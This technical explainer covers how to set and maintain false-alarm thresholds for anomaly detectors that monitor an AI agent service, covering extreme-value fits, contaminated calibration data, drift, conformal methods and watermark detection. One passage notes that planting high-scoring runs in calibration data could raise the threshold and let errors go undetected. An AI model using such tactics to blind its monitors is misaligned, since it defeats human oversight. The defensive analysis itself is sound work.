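SPOT stores only the excesses, and on a 2017 laptop it handled more than 1,000 values a second. A service with 100,000 runs a day averages just over one a second, so SPOT is fast enough. SPOT leaves alarms out of its threshold updates, which prevents obvious errors from raising the threshold but also discards the highest normal scores. It may therefore be slow to correct a first threshold that is too low.

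The second algorithm, DSPOT (Drift SPOT), handles values whose typical level changes over time. It subtracts the average of the last d normal values from each new value and runs SPOT on the differences. It still assumes that the distribution of these differences stays the same.

Siffer and colleagues first tested SPOT on simulated Gaussian noise with α = 0.001, where the correct threshold is 3.09. The average error in the threshold shrank as more values arrived and converged to the same level for initial batches of 300 to 5,000 values. A small error in the threshold can still cause a large error in the false-positive rate, because the Gaussian tail is steep. For example, a threshold 5% too low raises the rate from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

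Their main test on real data looked for network scans, in which an attacker sends many SYN packets (requests to open a connection). They measured the share of SYN packets in successive 50-millisecond windows, set the initial threshold from 1,000 windows of one day's traffic, and ran SPOT on the next day's with α = 0.0001. When they counted every network flow in a flagged window as flagged, SPOT caught 86% of the malicious flows, with a false-positive rate below 4%. That rate doesn't show whether SPOT met the 0.01% target, because the target applies to windows and one flagged window may contain many harmless flows. They used labels only to evaluate the results, and the results were good for any α between 0.001 and 0.00001.

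The tests of DSPOT are closer to demonstrations. On minute-by-minute share prices of the French electricity company EDF, it flagged the fall after an explosion at a nuclear plant in February 2017. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper threshold stayed too high after about 9,000 minutes, because the algorithm keeps every past excess and the series had more upward peaks early on. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent excesses, which would leave fewer data points for the fit.

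### Where the extrapolation fails

Siffer and colleagues' method assumes independent values from a single-peaked distribution, although they describe it as making no assumption about the distribution. It also depends on a good choice of u. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that setting u too high leaves few excesses, so the estimates vary widely, while setting it too low biases the fit by including scores from outside the tail. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile because a graphical method for choosing u was less stable and tended to give absurd values.

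The service's original 1,000 calibration runs leave 20 excesses above the 98th percentile, which gives ξ a standard error of about 0.22. That uncertainty covers much of the range in the table above. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the same percentile but falls back on the plain quantile when there are fewer than 30 excesses. Under that rule, the threshold from a set of 1,000 runs would always be the plain quantile.

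Mixed traffic is harder to guard against. Suppose one normal run in 5,000 is a special audit job that scores far above all other normal runs. A calibration set of 10,000 runs contains two such jobs on average, but 14% of sets contain none. A curve fitted to a set without audit jobs reflects only ordinary runs, and the audit jobs alone then produce about 20 false alarms a day, twice the target. The theorem still holds for the mixture, but only for a cut-off so high that the calibration set has almost no scores above it.

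Many scores, such as probabilities and ratings out of ten, also have an upper limit. If the true shape is −0.3 and σ is 0.5, no normal run can score more than 1.67 above u. Operators who assume an exponential tail would set the threshold 2.65 above u. If the limit also applies to errors, the detector would never raise an alarm. A rating with only ten possible values is even less suitable, because its excesses take too few values to show the tail's shape.

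Repeated runs of the same task make the fit look more precise than it is, as with the high-confidence rank rule. Time-series detectors often have the same problem because they score overlapping windows, which makes the scores dependent. Siffer and colleagues leave dependent data to future work.

Even a small share of errors in the calibration data can distort the threshold, because POT uses only the top of the score distribution. Twenty errors are 0.2% of 10,000 runs, but if they all score above u, they make up a tenth of the 200 excesses. If some of them scored very high, they would make the tail look heavier and raise the threshold, so the detector would later miss similar errors.

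In *A feature-based framework for detecting technical outliers in water-quality data*, Talagala, Hyndman and colleagues (2019) use a procedure that is less exposed to this problem. They start from the lowest 50% of the scores, fit an exponential curve to the upper tail of that half, and test the next score up against it. If the score passes, they add it to the normal group and update the threshold. They flag the first score that fails and every score above it. High scores can therefore influence the threshold only after passing the test. The procedure assumes that ξ is zero, so the threshold is too low if the true tail is heavy. On 5,402 readings from an Australian river, the best version caught five of seven errors and raised one false alarm. They set the threshold without labels but used experts' labels to rank combinations of scoring method, data transformation and variables, so a new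 user could not count on picking the best one.

A good tail fit also cannot correct scores that rise for reasons other than an anomaly. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025) found that two detectors apparently failed to follow trend changes in water-quality and online-payment data. Their scores rose during those changes, and POT raised false alarms as a result.

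### Comparisons with simpler thresholds

In *FourStat*, Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared POT with simpler rules on scores from their own time-series detector. They set each threshold from scores on normal training data and reported F1 for nine types of anomaly. They also tested *block maxima*, another extreme-value method that divides the training data into blocks and fits a curve to the highest score in each. The averages below give each anomaly type equal weight.

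| Threshold rule | Average F1 | Lowest and highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.29 | 0.06–0.62 |
| Mean + 5 standard deviations | 0.42 | 0.17–0.70 |
| Quantile | 0.29 | 0.08–0.65 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.49 | 0.29–0.68 |
| Block maxima | 0.46 | 0.28–0.77 |

POT beat the quantile on all nine types, though only by 0.66 to 0.65 on flat stretches. The fitted tail may not be the reason. Hadian and colleagues don't report the quantile level or the target rate for POT, so POT may simply have set higher thresholds. Higher thresholds generally helped on these data, since F1 rose steadily for eight of the nine types as the simplest rule's threshold went from two to five standard deviations. This is expected, because thresholds taken from training scores tend to be too low for new data. A fair test would give the quantile and POT the same target rate and compare the false-positive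 rates they achieve.

Hadian and colleagues also used labels to select the test series. They kept only series with clean training data and exactly one anomaly, and for this comparison only those where some threshold would have separated the anomaly perfectly. The best possible F1 was therefore 1, but every rule fell well short of it. They conclude that choosing a threshold without labels remains an open problem.

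Boggia and colleagues report strong results with POT, including a correlation of 0.967 between alarms and true labels on server data. However, they used the labels to choose the detector's settings and how to combine scores from different sensors. On the server data, it worked best to set a threshold for each of the 38 sensors and raise an alarm if any sensor exceeded its own. This can multiply the false-positive rate by up to 38, so an operator would have to divide α among the sensors. Correia and colleagues count POT among the parametric methods that people use in place of a truly unsupervised threshold.

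The spacecraft study avoided this problem by fixing all its settings in advance, without labels. But it targeted a 1% exceedance rate with u at the 98th percentile, so the threshold lay within the range of the calibration scores, and POT smoothed the upper tail of those scores without extrapolating beyond them.

With enough data, a plain percentile can set the threshold without a tail model. *DANTE* (2026), a system that searches LIGO gravitational-wave data for unusual signals, had 150,000 vetted background segments, equivalent to about 50 days of observation. To avoid imposing a tail model on scores from overlapping image patches, its first version set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the background scores, which left 1,500 segments above it. *DANTE* cautions that this fixes the 1% share only in the calibration sample and does not by itself establish the false-positive rate on new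 data.

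## When the normal data contain errors or no longer match the traffic

Both the rank-based rule and the fitted tail assume that the calibration set contains only normal runs and that future normal runs will resemble them. But people rarely check every run in the set, so some errors remain. Traffic also changes, for example when customers bring new tasks or a model update alters how the agents work. Hidden errors usually make the threshold too high, while a change in traffic can make it too high or too low.

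### Hidden errors in the calibration set

Errors tend to score high, so those in the calibration set take places near the top of the ranking and push the threshold up. Bashari, Sesia and Romano calculate the size of this effect in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose the set has n₀ normal runs and n₁ errors, and let H be the share of those errors that score above the threshold. Their lemma, slightly rearranged, is

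P(false alarm) ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (average of H − α)

The false-positive rate is therefore below the target whenever H is larger than α on average, which is true of any detector that does better than random guessing at its own threshold.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 calibration runs are errors and the target is 2%. The rule sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score. If 15 of the top 20 scores belong to errors, only five belong to normal runs. A new normal run exceeds the fifth-highest of 950 normal scores with probability 5/951, so the real false-positive rate is about 0.5%. The lemma gives the same figure when H is 15/50. The service then gets about 520 false alarms a day instead of 1,980. But without the hidden errors, the threshold would be at the 19th-highest normal score, so the detector now misses any error that scores between the 19th- and fifth-highest normal scores.

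A perfect ranking doesn't prevent this. If all 50 errors score above every normal run, the top 20 scores all belong to errors, so a new error exceeds the 20th-highest score with probability 20/51. The detector misses 61% of errors, even though a threshold between the two groups would catch them all. Whenever errors make up a larger share of the calibration set than α, recall on similar errors is at most roughly α divided by that share.

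When the target false-positive rate is low, a few errors in the calibration data can noticeably change the actual rate. If the operators in the running example had taken their 1,000 calibration runs straight from live traffic, about ten would have been errors. If five of those errors had been among the ten highest scores, the false-positive rate would have been about 0.5% instead of the intended 1%.

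*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a simpler argument. Each error in the calibration set takes the place of a normal item that would have scored the same or lower, so every conformal p-value stays the same or rises, and false alarms become rarer. The paper concludes that the method "fails safe", but higher p-values can also cause the detector to miss more errors.

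The effect reverses if the hidden errors score low. According to the physics paper, its argument also fails if someone deliberately places errors in the data, or if errors also enter the detector's training data. But if the operators keep the calibration runs out of training, false alarms can rise only slightly. Even if all 50 errors in the example score below the threshold, the top 20 scores belong to normal runs, and the false alarm rate is 20/951, or 2.1%. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would do better to plant high-scoring runs, since 20 of them could push the threshold above every normal score.

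### Deleting the highest scores

The highest scores in the calibration set are the most likely to be errors, but deleting them usually produces too many false alarms. This is because the method, which Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim, also deletes the highest-scoring normal runs, which should determine the threshold.

To continue the example, suppose 30 of the top 50 scores come from errors and 20 from normal runs. The operators correctly guess that the set contains 50 errors and delete the top 50 scores. The rule then sets the threshold at the 19th-highest of the remaining 950. If 16 of those 19 come from normal runs, the threshold is at the 36th-highest normal score in the original set, and the false-positive rate is about 3.8%. If the original set had contained no errors, deleting the top 50 runs would have raised the rate to 6.9%.

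Automatic cleaning methods can make this mistake even when operators don't supply a guess. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) introduces Bopeto, which left much less contamination in its test data but also found "anomalies" in data that had none. The paper suggests that some of the discarded normal items may be harmful to training. That could justify leaving them out when training a detector, but not when setting its threshold, because similar items will keep arriving in normal traffic.

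*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) studies a more careful version, which removes each calibration item whose anomaly score is above a fixed cut-off. The paper suggests setting the cut-off at a quantile of the scores from a small clean sample, if one is available. Trimming can help when the score clearly separates errors from normal items. It is riskier when the same score is used for both trimming and alarms, because every normal item removed then comes from the tail that sets the threshold.

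### Label-Trim

Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which uses a few human labels to avoid deleting normal runs. Reviewers label only the highest-scoring calibration runs. The operators then remove only the confirmed errors and apply the ordinary rank-based rule to the cleaned set.

If reviewers label the 50 highest-scoring runs in the example, the operators remove 30 errors and keep 20 normal runs. The threshold is then the 19th-highest of the remaining 970 scores, which belongs to one of those normal runs. This is the same threshold a completely clean set would give, even though 20 errors remain lower in the ranking.

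| Treatment of the 1,000 calibration runs | Runs left | Threshold, among the original normal scores | False-positive rate (target 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5th-highest | 0.5% |
| Naive-Trim: delete the top 50 | 950 | 36th-highest | 3.8% |
| Label-Trim: label the top 50, delete 30 errors | 970 | 19th-highest | 2.0% |
| Remove all 50 errors | 950 | 19th-highest | 2.0% |

Label-Trim's guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for clean data. If the remaining errors still tend to score high, the average false-positive rate is at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1), which is about 0.1 percentage points above the target here. The proof also requires a labelling budget of at most α(m + 1), or 20 labels. In tests, Bashari and colleagues found that false alarms also stayed under control with larger budgets.

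The main tests used nine data sets, 100 random splits of each, and detectors trained on data with the same share of errors as the calibration set. Six of the data sets had CIFAR-10 photographs as normal items and images from another collection as errors. The table shows averages over these six at a 1% target. Recall is relative to the recall with the uncleaned calibration set.

| Method | False-positive rate with 1% / 3% / 5% errors | Relative recall with 1% / 3% / 5% errors |
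|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% / 0.5% / 0.4% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% / 2.7% / 3.6% | 1.66 / 2.79 / 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 1.17 / 1.52 / 1.79 |
| All errors removed | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 1.17 / 1.55 / 1.96 |

When 5% of the reference set were errors, leaving them in cut recall roughly in half compared with a clean set. The loss was smaller, about 31%, at a 3% false-alarm target, because errors distort the extreme tail most. Naive-Trim had the highest recall, but only because its threshold was too low. Its threshold was too low even though Bashari and colleagues gave it the true share of errors, which operators would have to guess.

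They also tried using the 50 labels on randomly chosen runs and calibrating only on those that turned out to be normal. On the image data, this caught nothing, since a 1% target requires at least 99 clean runs. On *shuttle*, a standard data set of numerical measurements, it did worse than calibrating on the contaminated set unchanged. When 3% of the *shuttle* calibration data were errors, Label-Trim with 40 to 50 labels did nearly as well as calibrating on a fully clean set.

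All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise errors. The tests used the known answers as labels, but reviewers of agent runs will make mistakes. If they label normal runs as errors because they look odd, Label-Trim starts to behave like Naive-Trim. The confirmed errors also can't give a fair estimate of recall, because reviewers saw only runs that scored high.

### Testing a batch for errors

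Operators who already have some clean runs can test whether a new batch is clean enough to use for calibration. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) developed such tests in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* for organisations that buy or share data, such as hospitals that need more X-ray images of a rare disease. The buyer sets a limit on the proportion of errors, and the test rejects a supplier when there is strong evidence that its data exceed that limit.

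One version counts large conformal p-values. A normal run has a 90% chance of a p-value above 0.1. If at most 5% of a batch of 1,000 runs are errors, at least 855 p-values should be above 0.1 on average. A count of 810 would be strong evidence that more than 5% of the runs are errors. Vejling and colleagues calculate how far the count can fall by chance, without assuming any particular distribution, so that the probability of wrongly rejecting an acceptable batch stays below a chosen level.

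A batch that passes may still contain more errors than the limit allows. The test cannot detect errors that score like normal runs, and it cannot show whether the reference set is clean.

### When normal traffic changes

If normal runs change, old and new runs are no longer exchangeable and the rank-based guarantee fails. More calibration data from the old traffic then only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

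For the simple detector that counts tool calls, normal runs have a mean of 20 calls and a standard deviation of 5. If the counts follow a bell curve, a threshold of 31.6 calls gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If customers then bring harder tasks and the mean rises to 25, the rate becomes 9.2%, or roughly 9,100 false alarms a day. If the mean instead falls to 15, false alarms drop to about 40 a day. Errors then need to differ much more from normal runs to raise an alarm, although the operators may see the drop in false alarms as an improvement.

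A change in the spread of the scores can have a similar effect even if the average stays the same. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) reports this effect for watermarks in language models. A watermark is a hidden preference for certain words that a model's owner adds to recognise the model's text later, for example after someone steals the model. The detector looks for watermarked text, so the normal data are texts without a watermark.

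A model's owner can most easily collect unwatermarked text by generating it with the model before adding the watermark. Using two open-weight models, the researchers set a threshold that flagged 1% of such text and applied it to new text from four sources.

| Source of innocent text | Flagged on OLMoE | Flagged on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the watermark | about 0.9% | about 0.9% |
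| Human writers | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| A model from another family | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| A harmlessly fine-tuned copy of the model | 4.5% | 3.2% |

The scores averaged close to zero for every source, but their standard deviation was about 0.9 for the model's own text and 1.0 to 1.3 for the others. If the scores follow a bell curve, increasing the standard deviation from 0.9 to 1.25 raises the alarm rate from 1% to 4.7%.

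### Thresholds for several sources

te Lintelo and colleagues solved the problem by calculating a separate 1% threshold for each of the four sources and using the highest. This keeps the false-positive rate near or below 1% for every source, whatever the mix. A single threshold from pooled data would control only the average rate, which depends on how much of each source is in the pool.

They could not have known in advance which source to use, because the highest threshold came from the fine-tuned copy for three of the six watermarked versions of the two models, from human text for two and from the other model family for one. On fresh text, the three outside sources had false-positive rates between 0.4% and 1.3% for all eight models in the study, averaged over the versions of each model. The detector still caught 92.5% of watermarked texts on average. This is good evidence that the method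 works for known sources, but it does not show whether the method would work for a fifth source that differs from them all.

The operators of the agent service could do the same with customers or types of task. However, splitting 1,000 calibration runs into four groups leaves 250 in each, and the threshold for a 1% target is then the second-highest score in each group. Such thresholds vary a lot by chance, and choosing the highest of the four tends to give one that is too high. With 20 groups of 50 runs, no group has enough data for a 1% target.

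Another option is to give each group its own threshold. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) compared this with a shared threshold in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*. They tested six kinds of watermark on three families of language models and 11 languages, with a false-positive target of 1%. The table shows average results for four of the 36 combinations.

| Watermark and model | AUROC | Recall, shared threshold | Recall, one threshold per language |
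|---|---|---|---|
| KGW on Mistral, base model | 0.999 | 99% | 99% |
| Unigram on Gemma, base model | 0.986 | 0% | 80% |
| XSIR on Qwen, base model | 0.978 | 22% | 79% |
| KGW on Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.900 | 39% | 41% |

For Unigram on Gemma, the cause was unrepresentative calibration data. About 7% of Gemma's unwatermarked text was in a different language from the one requested, and this text had raised the shared threshold from 4.53 to 14.14. After Nemecek and colleagues removed wrong-language text, recall on the remaining text rose from 0% to 98.7%. Because the wrong-language text in the calibration pool was unwatermarked, removing it is safe only if the detector also filters such text out of live traffic. Otherwise the detector could falsely flag much of it.

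For XSIR on Qwen, removing such text did not help, because innocent text scored differently in different languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised English recall from 17% to about 69% but lowered Hindi recall from 82% to about 53%. The shared threshold had therefore been too low for Hindi and must have flagged more than 1% of innocent Hindi text.

Separate thresholds help much less when errors and normal items overlap within each group. For instruction-tuned models, average recall under the shared threshold was below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations. It seems doubtful that this is mostly a calibration problem, since separate thresholds changed average recall by less than five percentage points in 14 of those combinations. Nemecek and colleagues describe it that way because AUROC almost always stayed above 0.5, but a detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 and still have low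 recall at any threshold that keeps false positives to 1%.

### Reweighting old data

Collecting a new calibration set takes time. *Weighted conformal methods* reuse the old one but give more weight to calibration runs that resemble current traffic. They assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs has changed but normal runs with a given kind of input still score as before.

Each calibration run gets a weight w, equal to how common its kind of input is now divided by how common it was in the calibration set. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) gives the weighted p-value for a new run with score s and weight w_new as

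p = (total weight of calibration runs with scores ≥ s, plus w_new) / (total weight of all calibration runs, plus w_new)

If all weights are 1, the weighted p-value equals the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose the calibration set has 900 short tasks and 100 long ones, but half of current tasks are long. Short tasks then get a weight of 5/9 and long ones a weight of 5. A new long run arrives, and five calibration runs, all long, score at least as high. Its ordinary p-value is 6/1,001, or 0.6%, which would raise an alarm at a 1% target. Its weighted p-value is 30/1,005, or 3.0%, which is too high to raise an alarm.

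In a simulated example, Hennhöfer and colleagues found that such weights restored control over the expected share of alarms that are false. But the method requires every kind of input in current traffic to have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. If customers start using a tool that no calibration run could have used, the calibration set has no runs with that tool to reweight.

Kinds of input that are rare in the calibration data are also a problem. If only ten of the 1,000 calibration runs were long tasks but half of current tasks are, each long calibration run gets a weight of 50. The smallest possible p-value for a new long run is then 50/1,050, or 4.8%, so no long run can raise an alarm at a 1% target, however strange it is. A randomised p-value can go below this limit, but it makes the result depend more on chance.

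*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes that the true weights are unknown in practice, and operators have to estimate them from old and new inputs. This is especially risky in anomaly detection, because live traffic contains errors. If one kind of failure becomes more common, the estimate gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble it, and new failures of that kind look less unusual. The weight is the same ratio that Blanchard and colleagues use to find errors. Operators should therefore base the weights on features that a failure would not change, such as the customer or the language of the request, and leave out symptoms of failure such as the number of tool calls.

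### Testing for change with martingales

Before adjusting anything, operators need to know whether the traffic has changed. A *conformal test martingale* checks this continuously without labels. Its value is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against exchangeability.

Each new run gets a p-value based on its rank among all the runs so far, with ties broken at random. If the runs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A simple bet multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p) after each run, so a p-value of 1/16 doubles the stake and a p-value of 1 halves it. The average multiplier for a uniform p-value is 1, so the expected stake stays constant if nothing changes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 times its starting value is then at most 1%, however long the test continues. In the earlier example, where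 the average number of tool calls rose by one standard deviation, the stake would reach that level after about a dozen runs if the bet started at the moment of the change.

While nothing changes, the stake tends to shrink, so a later change takes longer to detect. Restarting the bet solves this, but each restart adds another chance of a false warning. Repeated runs of the same task and weekly patterns in traffic also violate exchangeability, and can set off the test when nothing important has happened. If the test starts with clean calibration runs and continues with live traffic, the errors in the traffic may be enough to set it off. With 100,000 runs a day, the test may also detect changes too small to matter for the threshold.

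*WATCH* (2025) combines martingales with weighted p-values so that the test can adapt to a change in the mix of inputs. A warning then means that either the estimated weights are wrong or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and operators still have to find out which. A martingale based on anomaly scores has a similar limitation, because new failures and harmless new tasks can both raise the scores.

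### When recalibration hides new errors

Recalibrating automatically instead of investigating can hide failures. Suppose the operators set each day's threshold so that it would have flagged 1% of the previous day's runs. One morning, a faulty update makes 5,000 runs a day fail, and all of them score higher than any normal run. The old threshold catches them all on the first day, but the new threshold catches only about 1,000 on the second. About 4,000 failures a day then go unnoticed, yet the problem seems almost solved because the number of alarms has dropped from nearly 6,000 to about 1,000.

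Leaving flagged runs out of the recalibration causes the opposite problem. Suppose traffic contains no errors and never changes, and the operators repeat Naive-Trim every day, setting each threshold at the top 1% of the previous day's unflagged runs. On the second day, the detector flags 1.99% of runs, because the highest-scoring 1% are missing from the calibration data. By the tenth day it flags 9.6%, and by the thirtieth 26%.

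Gradual failures are harder to notice because they don't set off thousands of alarms on the first day. DSPOT, the streaming method that subtracts a recent average from each value, can absorb a slowly worsening fault into that average.

A safer approach is to keep a fixed set of checked runs and keep calculating what the old threshold would flag. If its flag rate rises, someone should check a sample of the newly flagged runs before the operators replace the threshold. If most are harmless, the operators can add recent traffic to the calibration set and use Label-Trim on the set's highest scores, which removes confirmed errors but keeps unusual normal runs.

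## Setting the threshold from unlabelled data by estimating the proportion of errors

Operators who have only unlabelled traffic can guess the proportion of errors, π, and flag that share of the traffic with the highest scores. If they have no basis for a guess, they can use an automatic rule that derives a threshold from the scores, which also gives an estimate of π.

### When the guess is wrong

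Suppose the service in the example had a detector that scored all of the day's 1,000 errors above every normal run. Flagging the top 1% of runs would then catch every error without a false alarm. The table shows what happens if the operators guess half or twice the true proportion of errors.

| Assumed π | Alarms a day | Errors caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
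| 0.5% | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 1% (correct) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

Both wrong guesses of the proportion of errors give the same F1, but the high one leads to 1,000 unnecessary reviews a day and the low one lets 500 errors through.

A fixed π also produces the same number of alarms every day, so it hides a rise in errors just as daily recalibration does. If all failures stopped, the operators would still get 1,000 alarms, all of them false.

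### Automatic rules and the shapes they assume

The simplest automatic rules flag scores far above most others. They often use medians and quartiles, because a few very high scores barely change these but can greatly inflate a mean or standard deviation. The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their median, and a common threshold is the median plus 3 MADs. The *interquartile rule* sets the threshold at Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of the scores lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3. Both rules assume that errors are a minority, and their multipliers suit cases where the scores of error-free data follow a bell curve.

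*Otsu's method*, which comes from image processing, assumes instead that the scores form two groups. It tries every threshold and keeps the one that minimises

w₀ × (variance of the scores below) + w₁ × (variance of the scores above)

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of items below and above the threshold.

All three rules flag some traffic even when it contains no errors. The next table gives the share of error-free traffic that each rule would flag, calculated from the formulas for two distributions of normal scores.

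| Rule | Bell curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Median + 3 MADs | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Otsu's method | 50% | 20% |

With 100,000 runs a day, the interquartile rule would produce about 350 false alarms a day if the scores are bell-shaped and 4,800 if they are exponential. The shape depends on the detector, so a rule that works with one detector may fail with another on the same data. *K4* points out that detectors based on density estimates often give scores that look exponential or gamma-distributed.

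Otsu's method works especially badly when errors are rare. Splitting off 1% of the runs hardly reduces the variance within the groups unless those runs score extremely far from the rest. If the scores of normal runs and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, and 1% of runs are errors, the two averages must be about nine standard deviations apart before Otsu's threshold falls between them. With a smaller gap, the threshold falls in the middle of the normal runs.

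A *fitted mixture* makes the assumption about shape explicit. It describes the scores by the density

f(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) + π f₁(s)

where f₀ is the curve for normal items and f₁ the curve for errors. The analyst chooses a family of curves for each, finds the parameters and the value of π that make the observed scores most probable, and flags an item if π f₁(s) is larger than (1 − π) f₀(s). The fit can be excellent and the estimate of π still wrong, because different families can describe the same scores almost equally well.

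### One histogram, six thresholds

Suppose the operators take 1,000 runs from the day's traffic and get these whole-number scores:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 400 | 240 | 150 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Most runs form a long, thinning tail, and ten runs sit apart at 12. Six rules give six different thresholds.

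| Rule | Lowest score flagged | Runs flagged | Implied π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of a geometric curve and a narrow group near 12 | 12 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 8 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) | 6 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Median + 3 MADs | 5 | 70 | 7.0% |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 4 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Otsu's method | 3 | 210 | 21.0% |

The geometric curve in the first row is the whole-number version of an exponential. Replacing it and the narrow group with two bell curves gives a very different answer. If the fit starts from Otsu's split, it flags at least 210 runs, because the wider curve has to cover both the long tail of ordinary runs and the ten runs at 12.

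If those ten runs are the errors, the first rule is right. But they could instead come from a rare, harmless audit job, with the errors scattered among the ordinary scores. The histogram would look the same in both cases, so the data alone do not determine π.

PyThresh's *A Python Toolbox for Outlier Detection Thresholding* offers more than 30 automatic rules, from simple ones like these to methods from graph theory and topology. The rules require only that higher scores mean a more likely error. PyThresh evaluates each rule by comparing its result with what the same detector would achieve at the true π, which helps to separate the rule's quality from the detector's. On this basis, it rates a regression-based rule called CLF as the most robust. It also recommends three others for general use, including MIXMOD, which fits a mixture.

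Another approach is to choose the rule based on the histogram of scores. *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)* (Smits, 2026) does this for time series using β, the share of the scores' total variance that Otsu's split explains. If β is above 0.75, the system uses Otsu's method, and if it is below 0.40, it uses a MAD rule. In between, it uses Otsu's estimate of π but caps it at twice the MAD estimate.

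On the 19 datasets of a public benchmark, this hybrid had an average F1 of 0.228, compared with 0.142 for a fixed threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. On room occupancy data, where 18% of the items were anomalies, the fixed threshold caught none of them and the hybrid reached an F1 of 0.67. The hybrid failed on a network traffic dataset in which 69% of the items were attacks, with an F1 below 0.1 even though the AUROC was 0.93.

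The limits on β are questionable, however. A single bell curve with no errors gives a β of 0.64, and an exponential curve gives 0.65. Both values fall in the middle range, although each curve has only one group. For error-free scores on a bell curve, the hybrid would flag about 4% to 5% of items. Under the formula, the MAD estimate of π also cannot fall below 1.5%, so it suits data with many errors better than a service where 1% of runs fail.

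### A probability distribution for π

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor’s Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, estimate a probability distribution for π rather than a single value, to show how uncertain the estimate is. Their method combines several detectors, so it depends less on the quirks of any one score.

1. Score every item with several detectors, ten in the main tests. Take logarithms to shorten the long tails and rescale each detector's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each item is now a point with ten coordinates.
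2. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these points. The method uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that leaves the number of clusters open and allows tiny clusters beside very large ones.
3. Sort the clusters from most to least unusual. A cluster's rank depends on its mean score divided by one plus its standard deviation, averaged over the detectors, so a tight cluster of high scores comes first.
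4. Give each cluster a probability of consisting of errors, on the condition that all the more unusual clusters do.
5. Combine these probabilities with the sizes of the clusters to get a distribution for π, and flag the share of items equal to its mean.

The method assumes that every cluster contains either only errors or only normal items. If c_k means that the k-th cluster consists of errors, the probability that exactly the first k clusters do is

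P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(c_k | c_{k−1}) × (1 − P(c_{k+1} | c_k))

Suppose the most unusual cluster holds 1% of the runs and the next one 3%. The first has a 99% probability of consisting of errors. If it does, the second has a 30% probability of doing so too. All other clusters are normal. Then π is 1% with probability 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, 4% with probability 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297, and zero otherwise. The mean is 1.9%, so the service flags 1,900 of its 100,000 runs. Even with a perfect ranking, this gives 900 false alarms if π is really 1% and misses more than half the errors if it is 4%. The distribution is more useful here than its mean, because operators can see from it that they need to find out what the second cluster is. Perini and colleagues also recommend showing users such alternatives, so that users can apply what they know about the data.

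The conditional probabilities in step 4 follow an S-shaped curve with two parameters. The user sets these parameters by estimating the probability that the data contain no errors and the probability that more than 15% of the items are errors. Both estimates default to 1%. The method also rules out values of π above roughly 25%.

These answers have more influence than a starting guess would, because the method adjusts the curve until the final distribution agrees with both. So with the default settings, the most unusual cluster has a 99% probability of consisting of errors, regardless of the data. Even on a day without failures, the service would get alarms for about as many runs as that cluster contains.

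Perini and colleagues compared the method with 21 automatic rules on 22 datasets, two of which came from wind turbines with ice on their blades. They applied the rules to the scores of each of the ten detectors separately and averaged each rule's estimates over the detectors.

| Method | Average error in π, percentage points | Average relative loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perini and colleagues | 2.6 | 0.117 |
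| MTT, a modified Thompson tau test for outliers | 3.3 | not in the top three |
| QMCD, a quantile rule | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| KARCH, the mean plus one standard deviation | not in the top three | 0.279 |

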